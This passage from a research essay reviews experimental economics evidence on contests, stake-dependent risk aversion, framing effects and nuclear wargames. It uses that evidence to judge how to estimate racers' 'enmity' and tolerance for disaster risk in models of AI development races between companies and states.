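The bound still assumes that people work out their best bid correctly. Half the prize was one of the most common bids. When Sheremeta described a $100 version of the contest at more than half a dozen universities, full-time faculty very commonly answered $50. It seems likelier that half the prize sounded reasonable to them than that they valued the win itself at $100 or more, as the bound would imply.

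### Bidding for a prize of zero

A contest with no prize is a more direct test. Sheremeta (2010), in *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests*, had groups of four compete for a prize of 120 experimental francs, worth $2. At the end, participants received another 120 francs and could bid in one more contest, where the prize was 0. He told them they would have to pay their bids and would learn only whether they had won.

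When the prize is zero, players who care only about money should bid nothing, and 58% did. About 30% bid between 1 and 30 francs, and 12% bid more than 30 francs (50 cents). The average bid was 11.8 francs, which implies a *w* of 11.8 × 16/3 = 62.9 francs, or $1.05. Adding this to the 120-franc prize gives a predicted bid of 34.3 francs in the ordinary contest. The actual average was 34.1 francs, above the 22.5 predicted for players with no wish to win.

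This agreement is impressive because the zero-prize bids were not part of the ordinary contest, but there are two reasons to discount it. The first is that the same *w* fits only part of a second version of the contest, in which players first competed in pairs and the winners met in a final. It predicts an average bid of 45.7 in the final, close to the actual 47.2, but its first-stage prediction of 27.1 is 43% higher than the actual 18.9.

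The other reason is how participants were paid. Their zero-prize bids were always deducted from their earnings, but only five of the 30 ordinary rounds counted for money, so each franc bid in an ordinary round cost a sixth of a franc on average. If winning any round had been worth 62.9 real francs to participants, much higher bids would have been justified in the ordinary rounds, about 93 francs by the same formula. The two estimates agree only if people treated every round as though it counted, or enjoyed the last win much more than the others.

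Someone who expects the other three to bid a total of 35 francs should bid nothing unless winning is worth more than 35 francs to them, so many of the 58% may have enjoyed winning a little. This might be why they still bid 31 francs on average when there was a prize, since a *w* of 35 would raise the equilibrium bid from 22.5 to about 29.

### Rival explanations

Several other things could push bids above the equilibrium, and some of them predict a different result when the prize is zero:

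| Explanation | Bid when the prize is zero |
|---|---|
| Wish to win | Above zero |
| Misjudged probabilities | Zero |
| Spite about the rival's earnings | Zero |
| Mistakes | Above zero |
| Wanting to please the experimenter | Above zero |

People who overestimate their chance of winning still have no reason to bid for a prize worth nothing. Misjudged probabilities also explain overbidding poorly in contests with few players. According to Sheremeta's survey, the usual distortion of probabilities lowers the equilibrium bid with two players from 25% of the prize to 13%, because each player has a fairly large chance of winning and underestimates it. The distortion raises the bid only when there are many players, and with 15 players the bid rises from 6% to 7%.

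Spite can also raise bids. Suppose a player would give up *k* dollars to make the rival a dollar poorer. In a two-player contest, winning gains the player *v* and denies the rival *v*, so the equilibrium bid is (1 + *k*)*v*/4. A *k* of 0.81 produces the same $3.62 average as a *w* of $6.48, so ordinary bids cannot distinguish spite from a value of winning. But when the prize is zero, losing costs the rival nothing, so a purely spiteful player would bid nothing. Both motives may be common. An experiment by Mago and colleagues, which the survey describes, found a positive value of winning in 51% of participants and a concern for earning more than others in 67%.

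#### Mistakes are harder to rule out

Bids cannot be negative, so confused participants in a zero-prize contest can only bid too much. But Sheremeta's participants had already played 60 rounds before the zero-prize contest, and those who bid more in it also bid more for real prizes, even after he controlled for how well they had understood the instructions. As he acknowledges in his survey, participants may also feel obliged to bid because the experimenter has asked for a bid.

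Other experiments suggest that mistakes matter a great deal. If people choose partly at random, as in quantal response equilibrium, average bids should depend on the largest bid the rules allow. In another experiment, Sheremeta gave groups of four either 60 or 40 francs each to bid with, for a prize of 120. Neither limit affects someone who intends to bid the equilibrium 22.5. Lim and colleagues varied the number of players instead. Here is the *w* that the formula gives for each version:

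| Contest | Average bid above or below equilibrium | Implied *w* as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 4 players, 40 francs to bid with | 7% below | −7% |
| 4 players, 60 francs to bid with | 30% above | 30% |
| 2 players (Lim and colleagues) | 30% above | 30% |
| 4 players (Lim and colleagues) | 61% above | 61% |
| 9 players (Lim and colleagues) | 230% above | 230% |

Having 20 francs less to spend should not make anyone's enjoyment of winning negative. Not all of the gap needs to be error, though, because the lower limit prevents keen bidders from bidding above 40, and people with more money may feel freer to spend it. The survey found that overbidding also rises with the size of the allowance across studies. It fitted a straight line to this relationship, but a reanalysis of the same data, *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments: A Comment On The Endowment Effect*,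 found support for a curve. The increase with the number of players could reflect greater pleasure in beating eight people than in beating one, but noisy choices would also produce it.

In a 2016 experiment, Sheremeta tested the explanations against each other. The same students also bid for a prize of zero, which measured their wish to win, chose how to divide money with a stranger, took a mathematics test, and answered three questions with tempting but wrong answers, which measured impulsiveness. Most of the measures, including the wish to win, predicted overbidding separately, but only impulsiveness remained significant when he analysed them together.

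This weakens the case for *w* but doesn't refute it. Impulsiveness was correlated with the wish to win, and both were measured roughly, with three questions and one zero-prize bid. Perhaps impulsive people want to win more, or perhaps they bid on a feeling and would reconsider if somebody showed them the arithmetic. A race model should treat the first as a preference and the second as error, but we can't tell from these data how much there is of each.

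#### Joy of winning or pain of losing

Even a perfect estimate of *w* cannot distinguish enjoyment of winning from dislike of losing. If losing hurts as much as giving up *d* dollars, the player's expected payoff is *v* × P(win) − *d* × P(lose) − *b*. Since P(lose) is 1 − P(win), this equals (*v* + *d*) × P(win) − *d* − *b*. The −*d* term is constant, so the player bids like someone who enjoys winning as much as gaining *d* dollars. Sheremeta's survey found no contest experiments that distinguish the two motives.

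Enjoying a win and disliking a loss to the rival have different effects in a race that can end in disaster. In the earlier example, winning pays $100, losing pays $50, a disaster pays nothing and *e* is 0.6. That *e* fits a player who gets an extra $25 worth of enjoyment from winning. It also fits a player for whom losing to the rival feels $10 worse, but who doesn't have that feeling after a disaster, because nobody wins. Moving a *w* from a lottery contest into a race model therefore requires an assumption about how players feel when nobody wins.

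### Where overbidding shrinks or disappears

In a rank-order tournament, each player's score is their effort plus some luck, and the highest score wins. Sheremeta's survey reports that average effort in tournament experiments is close to what theory predicts for people who care only about money. If people brought a fixed wish to win to every competition, their effort would exceed that prediction in tournaments too. Armstrong and colleagues' race is closer to a tournament than to a lottery, since the highest score always wins, so the best laboratory guess for *w* in their model might be near zero.

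Replacing the lottery with a shared prize also lowers bids, as Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018) found in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*. Each player receives a share of the prize equal to their share of the bids, which leaves average earnings and the equilibrium unchanged for risk-neutral players. The lower bids fit the idea of a *w*, because a shared prize has no winner. They also fit the idea of mistakes, because sharing shows players directly what each bid earns, whereas a lottery shows them only whether they won.

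*Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) describes an experiment in which two people who decided on a bid together bid 25% less than individuals did. But it also reports that when groups compete and each member decides separately how much to contribute, overbidding is even greater than between individuals. One explanation is that people are generous towards their own group and hostile to the other. Teams in AI strategy games decide together, which might make them compete less aggressively than the same people playing alone. In a government or a company, people make some decisions together and others separately.

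Rivals who talk to each other can avoid most of the wasteful spending in a contest. Two contestants who were allowed to communicate usually agreed to bid close to zero, and in other experiments people often settled a contest by tossing a coin, even when the result wasn't binding. People who want to win can still accept a coin toss, because it produces a winner.

### Races with several stages

Patent-race experiments are closer to AI development because players can see who is ahead. Zizzo (2002), one of the earliest, found that players who had progressed further spent more, according to Sheremeta's 2018 review. Causation could run either way, since players who spend more also progress further. Later experiments with races of several rounds found that effort falls as one player pulls further ahead. Weaker players also tend to reduce their effort against stronger ones in both lottery contests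 and tournaments.

This finding does not necessarily contradict the AI race experiment's headline result, that falling behind drives people to unsafe development, because a player who gives up acts differently in the two settings. In a patent race, giving up means spending less, whereas in the AI race experiment, a player with no hope of winning did best by choosing Unsafe every time. Neither finding shows whether a trailing company would take a gamble that could hurt everyone, because no player in either kind of experiment could cause a shared disaster.

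Races with several stages also select for aggressive players. In Sheremeta's two-stage contest, finalists bid 47.2 francs on average. In another version, a computer drew everyone's first-stage bids at random from earlier participants' bids, so aggressive players were no more likely than others to reach the final. The average bid in the final fell to 35.3 francs.

### From dollars to states and companies

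A *w* of $1.05 or $6.48 would matter to an actor competing over a market or for national security only if it grew with the prize. A fixed sum of a few dollars would be negligible next to a prize of billions, but a *w* equal to 72% of the prize would matter at any scale.

The experiments don't settle whether *w* is a fixed sum or grows with the prize. In the 2010 experiment, a contest with no prize and one with a $2 prize gave nearly the same *w*, which suggests a fixed sum. In the 2016 experiment, the prize was four times as large and the implied *w* six times as large, which suggests that it grows with the prize, although the two experiments also differed in the number of rivals and rounds. Sheremeta's survey leaves open whether *w* depends on the prize, on the number of contestants or on neither.

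The difference is large enough to change what a race model predicts. If coming second pays half as much as winning, a risk-neutral actor with no wish to win for its own sake has an enmity of 0.5. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team race, with µ = 1 and neither team knowing its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster at that enmity is zero. A *w* of 72% of the prize raises enmity to 1 − 0.5/1.72 = 0.71 and the risk to 30%. With the lowest and highest rates in the survey, the risk would be 8% and 42%.

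I wouldn't put any of these figures into a model of OpenAI or the Chinese government. The subjects were mostly students spending small sums provided by the experimenter. The leaders of AI companies have already won several rounds of competition, so they probably care more about winning than the average student does. They also have boards, lawyers and much more time to think, which might make them less impulsive. Nobody has measured either effect outside the laboratory.

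Some people will pay to win when there is nothing to gain, and they differ greatly in how much. This result carries over more easily to other settings. A modeller could give the racers different values of *w*, including zero for some, and check whether the conclusions still hold. In a model like Polborn's, where the most reckless player determines the outcome, the 12% who paid more than 50 cents for a win that earned them nothing matter more than the 58% who paid nothing.

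## Unpaid choices, small payments and large stakes

Participants in the contest experiments risked a few dollars of the experimenter's money, while players of an AI strategy game usually risk none. How much this matters depends on how far people's choices change when they have money at stake. Researchers have studied this with gambles ranging from a hypothetical $2 to several hundred thousand euros.

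### Induced value

Economists pay participants because of induced value, an idea Vernon Smith set out in 1976. An experimenter cannot see how much people value things, but can give an object a known value by promising money for it. A plastic token that can be exchanged for $5 is worth $5 to a participant, provided that they prefer more money to less, the payment depends on what they do, and the money outweighs boredom, politeness and any other motive. Without such a promise, Smith writes, a participant has no more reason to want the token than an investor has to buy Chrysler shares with no claim on the company's earnings.

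The only rewards in a strategy game are enjoyment, reputation and victory under the game's rules, no matter how well the player imitates the real actor.

Larger rewards would not fix this. Suppose a sponsor offered $10,000 to each member of the winning team in Intelligence Rising and nothing for any other ending. The players would concentrate hard, but each would have an enmity of 1, as anyone who only wants to win does. An analyst would learn about the sponsor's reward scheme, not the players' own preferences. In the AI race experiment, participants' choices did give evidence of their own preferences, but only over a £2 prize.

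An organiser could pay players for matching what the real actor decided. This works only when the real decision is already known, so it can't be used for the future decisions that race models are about.

### The lottery list

The standard test of how stakes affect risk tolerance comes from Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*. Participants chose between two lotteries in each row of a ten-row list. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. Both lotteries had a 10% chance of paying the higher amount in the first row, and that chance rose by ten percentage points per row to 100% in the last.

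A risk-neutral person chooses the safe lottery in the first four rows and the risky one after that. Someone who makes five safe choices will take the risky lottery when it has a 40% chance of paying 10 cents, but not when it has a 50% chance. Someone who makes seven safe choices will accept a 20% chance of getting 10 cents, but not a 30% chance. The experimenters then drew one row at random and paid participants according to their choice in it, so participants had a reason to answer every row truthfully.

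Most of the 212 participants were students, and some were business school faculty. They first completed the list for real money. Many then answered it with imaginary payoffs 20, 50 or 90 times as large, and most completed it again with those larger amounts paid in cash. To take part in the expensive round, they had to give up what they had won in the cheap one, and nobody declined. The average number of safe choices was:

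| Scale of the larger payoffs | Low payoffs, paid | Larger payoffs, imaginary | Larger payoffs, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 50 times | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising hypothetical payoffs had almost no effect on people's choices, while raising real payoffs made people much more cautious. At the largest scale, the safe lottery paid $180 or $144 and the risky one $346.50 or $9. Six of the 18 people who faced these lotteries would not accept any chance of getting only $9. Among the 93 people who chose under both hypothetical and real payoffs at 20 times the original scale, 44 were more cautious with real money and seven were less.

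The gap between imaginary and real choices is called hypothetical bias. Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, had defended the use of imaginary gambles by arguing that people often know how they would act in a real situation. But these participants apparently did not predict how careful they would become when the choices were real.

#### The effect of order

Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, pointed out that everyone who saw the large real payoffs had already completed the list with small ones. The extra caution might therefore have come partly from the order of the tasks. They gave 123 people the original list and then one with payoffs ten times as large, and gave another 55 people only the list with the larger payoffs.

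They measured each group's caution with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), assuming that the utility of an amount *x* is proportional to *x* to the power 1 − γ. A γ of 0 means risk neutrality, and a γ of 0.5 gives square-root utility. The average γ was 0.37 for the small payoffs, 0.74 for the large payoffs after the small ones, and 0.57 for the large payoffs alone. The larger scale therefore raised γ by 0.20, a little over half the apparent increase of 0.37.

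These differences are large when applied to a race model. In the earlier example, a player gets $100 for winning, $50 if the rival wins and nothing after a disaster. If the player has no wish to win for its own sake, their enmity is 1 − 0.5^(1 − γ). If waiting also carries an even chance of losing, the three coefficients imply that the player would deploy at disaster risks of up to 18%, 8% and 13% respectively. Just seeing a version with smaller payments first lowers the acceptable risk from 13% to 8%. Teams in a strategy game decide turn after turn, so every decision after the first could be affected in a similar way.

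Holt and Laury (2005), in a reply under the same title, ran the experiment again with 216 new participants. In the main part, each person saw only one version of the list, which removes any effect of order. The average number of safe choices was:

| | Low payoffs | Payoffs 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Paid | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Imaginary | 5.6 | 5.7 |

Larger real payments again made people more cautious, by one row of the list, but larger imaginary payments did not. The reply does not settle how much order matters at this scale, because one of its two tests found weak evidence of an effect and the other found none. Both groups of researchers agree, however, that larger real stakes increase caution.

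### When payment matters

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that compared different levels of payment. In gambles, bargaining and markets, higher pay usually left average behaviour about the same, though it often made people's choices less scattered. Introducing some payment tended to affect behaviour more than increasing an existing payment. The review is informal and covers studies that Camerer and Hogarth happened to know about, along with articles from four leading journals.

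Payment helped most with tasks where attention matters. In one study, people who earned 10 cents for each item recalled, with a bonus for the best, remembered 12.0 items from a list of accounting controls, against 9.8 for people on a flat fee. But payment sometimes made performance worse. People predicting which students had won honours did slightly worse when paid, because they abandoned a simple formula that worked and used their own judgement. A team also has to use judgement to estimate how close its rivals are, so payment might change its beliefs about *q*, the chance of losing by waiting, as well as its willingness to take risks.

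According to Camerer and Hogarth, unpaid participants tend to present themselves as more willing to take risks and more generous than they are when money is involved. These tendencies would push an estimate of enmity in opposite directions. Players who exaggerate their daring deploy at higher risks, which looks like high enmity, while those who exaggerate their generosity are more content to see a rival win, which looks like low enmity. It is not known which effect would be larger in an unpaid strategy game.

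More recent evidence is more favorable to unpaid choices. *On the Role of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, a 2023 paper, compared paid and unpaid groups of private investors, professional investors and students on four standard tasks and found no significant differences. An earlier version reported one small exception, that payment made students and professional investors slightly more cautious on Holt and Laury's list. The 2023 result doesn't conflict with the 2005 experiment, in which paid and unpaid people also made nearly identical choices when the payoffs were low.

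The choice of task may matter as much as payment. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates of risk-taking from 166 papers and found that they depend systematically on the procedure used to obtain them. For example, Holt and Laury describe how people look cautious when they say what they would pay for a lottery ticket and risk-seeking when they say what they would sell it for. A strategy game is a very unusual procedure, so its estimates might differ from those of a lottery list even if the stakes were equal.

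### Large sums, and what people do after losses

Few experimenters can afford to offer life-changing sums, but television companies can. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) analysed the choices of 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American versions of a game show. In the Dutch version, a contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, which contain prizes from one cent to €5 million, with an average of about €400,000. Each round, the contestant opens some of the other briefcases to see which prizes are gone. A banker then offers to buy the contestant's own briefcase, and the contestant either takes the money or plays on.

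At these stakes, contestants were only moderately cautious. Many refused offers worth 70% or more of the average remaining prize when that average was above €100,000. Earlier events in the game strongly affected their choices. Post and colleagues classified contestants as losers if their prospects had become poor compared with others in the same round, and as winners if their prospects had become good. In the Dutch version, winners accepted 25% of offers, losers only 14% and all other contestants 31%, although the banker made losers relatively generous offers.

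When Frank, a Dutch contestant, opened the briefcase holding €500,000, the average remaining prize fell from about €102,000 to €2,508. Two rounds later, he turned down a certain €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, and won €10.

The researchers staged the show in a classroom for real money to separate the effect of stakes from that of luck. The average prize was €40 for one group of 40 students and €400 for another. The two groups stopped at the same point on average and refused almost identical percentage offers. This seems to contradict Holt and Laury, who found a clear effect of scale. Caution may rise quickly between a few dollars and a few dozen dollars and then level off, or the excitement of the show may have made students judge each sum against the other prizes in the game. Two groups of 40 may also have been too small to reveal a modest difference.

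#### Expectations and enmity

Post and colleagues explain the pattern with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Common estimates are that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and that a gain or loss of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88. With these values, a coin flip between €25,000 and €75,000 is worth €44,169 to someone who expected €50,000. It is worth €52,255 to someone who had hoped for much more and still thinks of €75,000 as the normal result. That person would rather gamble than accept the average payoff of €50,000 for certain, which they would see as a loss.

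The same function, applied to the $100 race with its $50 for coming second, gives one player three different enmities:

| What the player had come to expect | Enmity | Highest risk of disaster accepted when *q* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 23% |
| $50 | 0.31 | 15% |
| $100 | 0.54 | 27% |

A player who had expected to win would accept almost twice as much risk as one who had expected to come second. A team that loses a long-held lead in a strategy game might therefore become reckless even if it values the prizes as much as before. Most race models give each actor a fixed enmity and leave out this effect. However, contestants on the show could lose only money they had hoped for, whereas a company or state facing a catastrophe would lose things it already has.

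### Rabin's argument

Rabin (2000), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, showed that estimating a person's attitude to risk from small gambles can predict implausibly extreme aversion to large ones, if we assume that people maximise the expected utility of their total wealth.

Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip that loses $100 or wins $110, no matter how rich or poor they were. In expected utility theory, the only reason to do so is that each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. To explain the refusal, a dollar at the top of this $210 range must add at most 10/11 as much utility as a dollar at the bottom. The person would also refuse the bet if they were $210 richer, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least another eleventh over the next $210, and so on. An extra dollar is therefore worth at most 39% as much after a gain of $2,100, and less than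 0.01% as much after a gain of $21,000.

All the dollars the person could ever win are therefore worth no more than 11 × $210 = $2,310 in total, at the value a dollar has to them today. Each dollar lost matters more as the person gets poorer, so a loss of about $1,650 already outweighs that maximum. A tighter calculation lowers this loss to $1,000, which means the person must refuse any coin flip that could lose $1,000, no matter how much it could win. Collins, in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet*, gives the example of a billion-dollar prize. Many people would refuse the small bet, but almost nobody would refuse the one with the billion-dollar prize.

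One way around this is to assume that people consider each gamble separately from their wealth. Holt and Laury did this and fitted a utility function in which relative risk aversion rises with the payoff. It fits their data well from a few dollars to a few hundred, but gives implausible values for much larger payoffs. By their formula, a coin flip between $200 and nothing is worth about $45 for certain, which is cautious but believable, while a coin flip between $1 million and nothing is worth only about $77. Post and colleagues note that Deal or No Deal contestants with these preferences would usually have accepted the banker's first offer, but none of the 151 contestants did.

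#### From a game to a catastrophe

A modeller who takes γ from a small-stakes game can either hold it constant, which ignores the evidence that caution rises with real payments, or let it rise with the stakes. Once γ reaches 1, a payoff of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so the player will not accept any risk of disaster, however small. At 90 times the original payoffs, Holt and Laury's participants were close to this point, with an average that corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.7 to 1, so a race model that extrapolated from them would predict that nobody races.

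Estimating enmity directly removes the need for γ, but the estimate may still depend on the size of the payments. If the payments in the $100 race rose tenfold, *e* might fall for two reasons. Players might be more cautious with larger sums, and a wish to win worth a fixed $25 would matter less, which alone would reduce *e* from 0.60 to 0.51. Experiments with small prizes may therefore overstate the enmity that the same people would show with more money at stake. An experimenter could test this by running the same race at three or four scales of payment. If *e* fell steadily, no single value would be safe to use. If it levelled off, the modeller would have some reason to apply the last value to slightly larger stakes.

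Even that would leave a gap between the largest payment and a catastrophe, because the worst outcome for a player in any of these experiments is earning little or nothing. Estimates of γ and *e* from such a task therefore contain no information about how people weigh their own deaths or anyone else's.

### What unpaid players may still show

No payment could reproduce a catastrophe, so this limitation is not specific to strategy games. The sessions with the largest lottery payoffs cost over $200 per person, and they showed only how people behave with a few hundred dollars at stake. An official who has spent years thinking about AI policy and risks nothing might make decisions closer to a real government's than a student risking £2 would.

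Unpaid professionals may also try hard. Camerer and Hogarth emphasise that many people enjoy mental effort, and that those people are especially likely to volunteer for experiments. Someone who plays a minister in front of colleagues also has a reputation to protect, which may matter more to them than a small payment. This effort could make the role-play more thoughtful, but a player who wants to look responsible may delay a launch that the real minister would approve.

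A more promising defence is that a game could get the direction of an effect right even if it gets the size wrong. If unpaid teams cut safety when a third competitor joins, real companies might too, though perhaps by a different amount. Race modellers often need this kind of comparison more than an absolute level of risk.

The defence needs its own evidence. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, distinguishes the effect of imaginary stakes on average behaviour from their effect on the difference between two conditions. Paid and unpaid people can behave alike on average and still respond differently when something changes. In the 2005 lottery experiment, for example, the paid group averaged 5.7 safe choices at low payoffs and the unpaid group 5.6. Raising the payoffs increased the average by a full safe choice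 in the paid group but by only 0.1 in the unpaid group, and the unpaid group's increase was not statistically significant. An experimenter using only imaginary money would have concluded that stakes do not matter.

Checking the defence for a strategy game would require four kinds of session, paid and unpaid, each with two and with three competitors. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many sessions as detecting one effect of the same size. The earlier comparison of two versions of Intelligence Rising needed about 150 sessions, so this one would need about 600, or more than 50 years at the facilitators' pace. It would be much quicker to start with online races that take a few minutes.

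## Wording, assigned roles and who plays

Even if players in an AI strategy game are well paid, an estimate of a president's enmity from their choices is right only if people who play presidents choose as presidents do. Players might instead follow the wording of the briefing or their own opinions.

### The name of the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, ran a version with several rounds, once with American college students and once with Israeli pilots and their instructors. They told some players it was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game, but kept the payoffs the same. About two-thirds of the students cooperated in the first round of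 the Community Game, compared with about one-third in the Wall Street Game.

People asked to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter far less than it did. Players with a reputation for cooperating were no more cooperative than the rest. An organiser who casts someone as a bold chief executive because colleagues call them bold may therefore gain little.

A shift from one-third to two-thirds in the share of players making a choice is a change of 1.39 in the log odds. Suppose that renaming a deployment game shifted choices by the same amount, that λ, the sharpness of players' choices, is 10, and that *q*, the chance of losing by waiting, is 0.5. An analyst who ignored the name would estimate enmity 0.28 higher under one name than under the other, and the highest risk of disaster that players seemed to accept would differ by 14 percentage points.

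Tore Ellingsen and colleagues later found a weaker effect. Players cooperated more in a Community Game than in a Stock Market Game when both chose at the same time. The difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other saw the move, and when only one of them had a choice. A name that made people want to cooperate should have worked in those versions too, so it seems more likely that the name changes what players expect of each other.

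In the deployment rule, a team's expectations about its rivals are part of *q*, not of enmity. If the word "race" makes a team expect its rivals to rush, the team will deploy at a higher risk even though its enmity has not changed. An analyst who did not ask the teams for their beliefs would attribute the whole change to enmity.

Both main sources of evidence on AI races have this problem. Intelligence Rising has winners and a collective loss, and the paid experiment called its task a "technological race". All the experiment's participants read the same words, so nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play the wording caused. A researcher could find out by keeping the payments identical but telling half the players that they are in a race with a winner, and the other half that they run a development programme with a bonus for finishing first.

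Neutral wording would not necessarily be more faithful to real decisions, because real leaders often hear about an "AI race" from advisers and newspapers, and that may affect their expectations too. It would be safer to estimate enmity under several descriptions of the game and give the modeller the full range of estimates.

### A nuclear game compared with a survey

Researchers who study nuclear war also lack data on the decisions that interest them, and some have turned strategy games into experiments. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) studied whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield warheads, make nuclear use more likely. They built an online game called SIGNAL, in which three players control the invented countries Green, Purple and Orange for up to five rounds. Players score points for building infrastructure, gaining resources and keeping territory.

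Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange has none. Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and tailored weapons as well in another 216. The game's rules determine the outcome of every action, so there is no facilitator whose judgement could differ between sessions. The 1,275 players came from a university laboratory, Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and a convenience sample.

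Reddie and Goldblum also gave 208 people a survey with three scenarios modelled on the game, about a rival's military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat. Respondents advised their country's leader. The published regression coefficients imply these rates of nuclear use:

| | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons too |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with any nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
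| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |
| Survey respondents who ranked nuclear use first | 9% | 15% |

Tailored weapons made a large difference in the survey and almost none in the game. The game was large enough to rule out a change of more than about nine percentage points in either direction. The gap between the effects in the survey and the game is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. (The paper's text gives the survey coefficient as 1.136, but its table has 1.316, which fits the other figures.)

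Part of the gap probably comes from the survey's design. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options while the others had one. Someone who ticks options freely is more likely to tick a nuclear one when there are three. When only the top recommendation counts, the gap is smaller and not statistically significant. A survey about AI that offered "deploy", "deploy to selected customers" and "deploy with monitoring" might likewise find more people willing to deploy than one that offered only "deploy".

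Reddie gave another explanation while the project was under way. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game* (2019), he argued that survey respondents have no stake in their answers, whereas players who know the conditions for winning are more likely to show how they would really respond. Having a stake plausibly makes players pay more attention and try harder. But SIGNAL's players wanted to win a game whose designers had chosen the conditions for winning, and in that game a nuclear strike that removes a rival's territory improves a player's relative score without killing anyone.

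The last round shows how strongly the rules can affect play. Everyone knew when the game would end, so a player could strike in the last round without retaliation. In about one game in ten, the first use of a nuclear weapon came in that round. AI strategy games may have a similar problem, because a team that deploys on the final turn does not have to play through the consequences. An organiser could end sessions at a random moment, as the paid race experiment did.

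### Cabinets in a crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used teams, which makes its International Crisis Wargame closer to an AI strategy game. Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played it in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and one online player was a former head of state. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour, "Other State", had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second scenario, Other State invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

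The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had a cyber exploit that could probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, some learned that Other State had such an exploit against them, some were in both situations and some in neither. Every team then wrote one plan, choosing from 16 listed actions. No team in the first scenario chose a nuclear attack. These are the results for the second:

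| Team's situation | Teams | Chose a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exploit, not vulnerable | 24 | 21% |
| Has an exploit and is vulnerable | 26 | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no exploit | 23 | 0% |
| Neither | 24 | 0% |

Many theorists had expected vulnerable states to strike first for fear of losing their weapons. Instead, the vulnerable teams were restrained, and all the attacks came from teams with an exploit. The percentages correspond to eight attacking teams. If the exploit had made no difference and teams had chosen independently, all eight would have been among the 50 teams with an exploit less than 1% of the time.

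This calculation is meaningful because the exploits were assigned at random. The players included naval officers, students and Silicon Valley engineers, who may differ greatly in how readily they would use force, but each kind of player was equally likely to get an exploit. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team may race because it has a bold leader, a close rival or a facilitator who talks a lot about competition, and the records are not enough to tell which of these is the cause.

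The format also produces data much faster. The teams had no live opponent and did not see the results of their plans, so a single session could include 16 teams that did not affect one another. The 97 teams in the second scenario took ten sessions. With independent teams, the 150 observations needed to compare two versions of Intelligence Rising might take 15 sessions instead of 150.

The same format would suit the deployment decision, with *r* and *q* assigned at random and each team submitting one written decision. This leaves out bluffing, treaties and sabotage, which are much of what makes a race interesting, but it provides the data needed to estimate enmity by regression.

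#### Players who change the briefing

The crisis game also shows why stating probabilities may not be enough. The two briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain language, yet teams tended to trust their exploit and play down their vulnerability. Some planned to repair the vulnerability, although the briefing said it was unclear how. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway.

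AI teams might likewise discount a stated risk of disaster because they were sure their engineers would fix the problem, which would lead an analyst to overestimate their enmity. A comprehension test would not catch this, because the players would remember the number correctly. In an online version of the crisis game, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who read the same material as a survey, but some players still made plans that discounted what the briefing said.

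Players drew on ideas about real countries even though the countries in the game were invented. Afterwards, 59% said they had thought of a particular country, and their examples included Crimea and Kuwait. American players in particular struggled to see why a state would go to war over a region without a strategic asset, and they paid a lot of attention to a port the briefing mentioned only in passing.

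#### Levels and differences

Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL's games, and 9% of the teams in the second crisis scenario used them. No state has used one in war since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, suggests that nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice because the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. AI strategy games could leave out similar obstacles. A chief executive who wants to deploy a dangerous system has to deal with employees, directors, insurers and regulators, and most of them are missing from a four-team game.

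A modeller who took the level of nuclear use from either game would be badly wrong about the real world. Differences between conditions may be more reliable, but they don't always hold when the method changes, as SIGNAL and its survey show. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games from early 2023 in which varying what players knew about how far a rival power had integrated AI into its security apparatus had no observed effect on strategy. The players had at least ten years of national security experience. But the games were about managing a crisis, and players could not respond by building AI faster, so the games did not test whether a more capable rival makes players hurry, as a race modeller might expect.

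### Officials and everyone else

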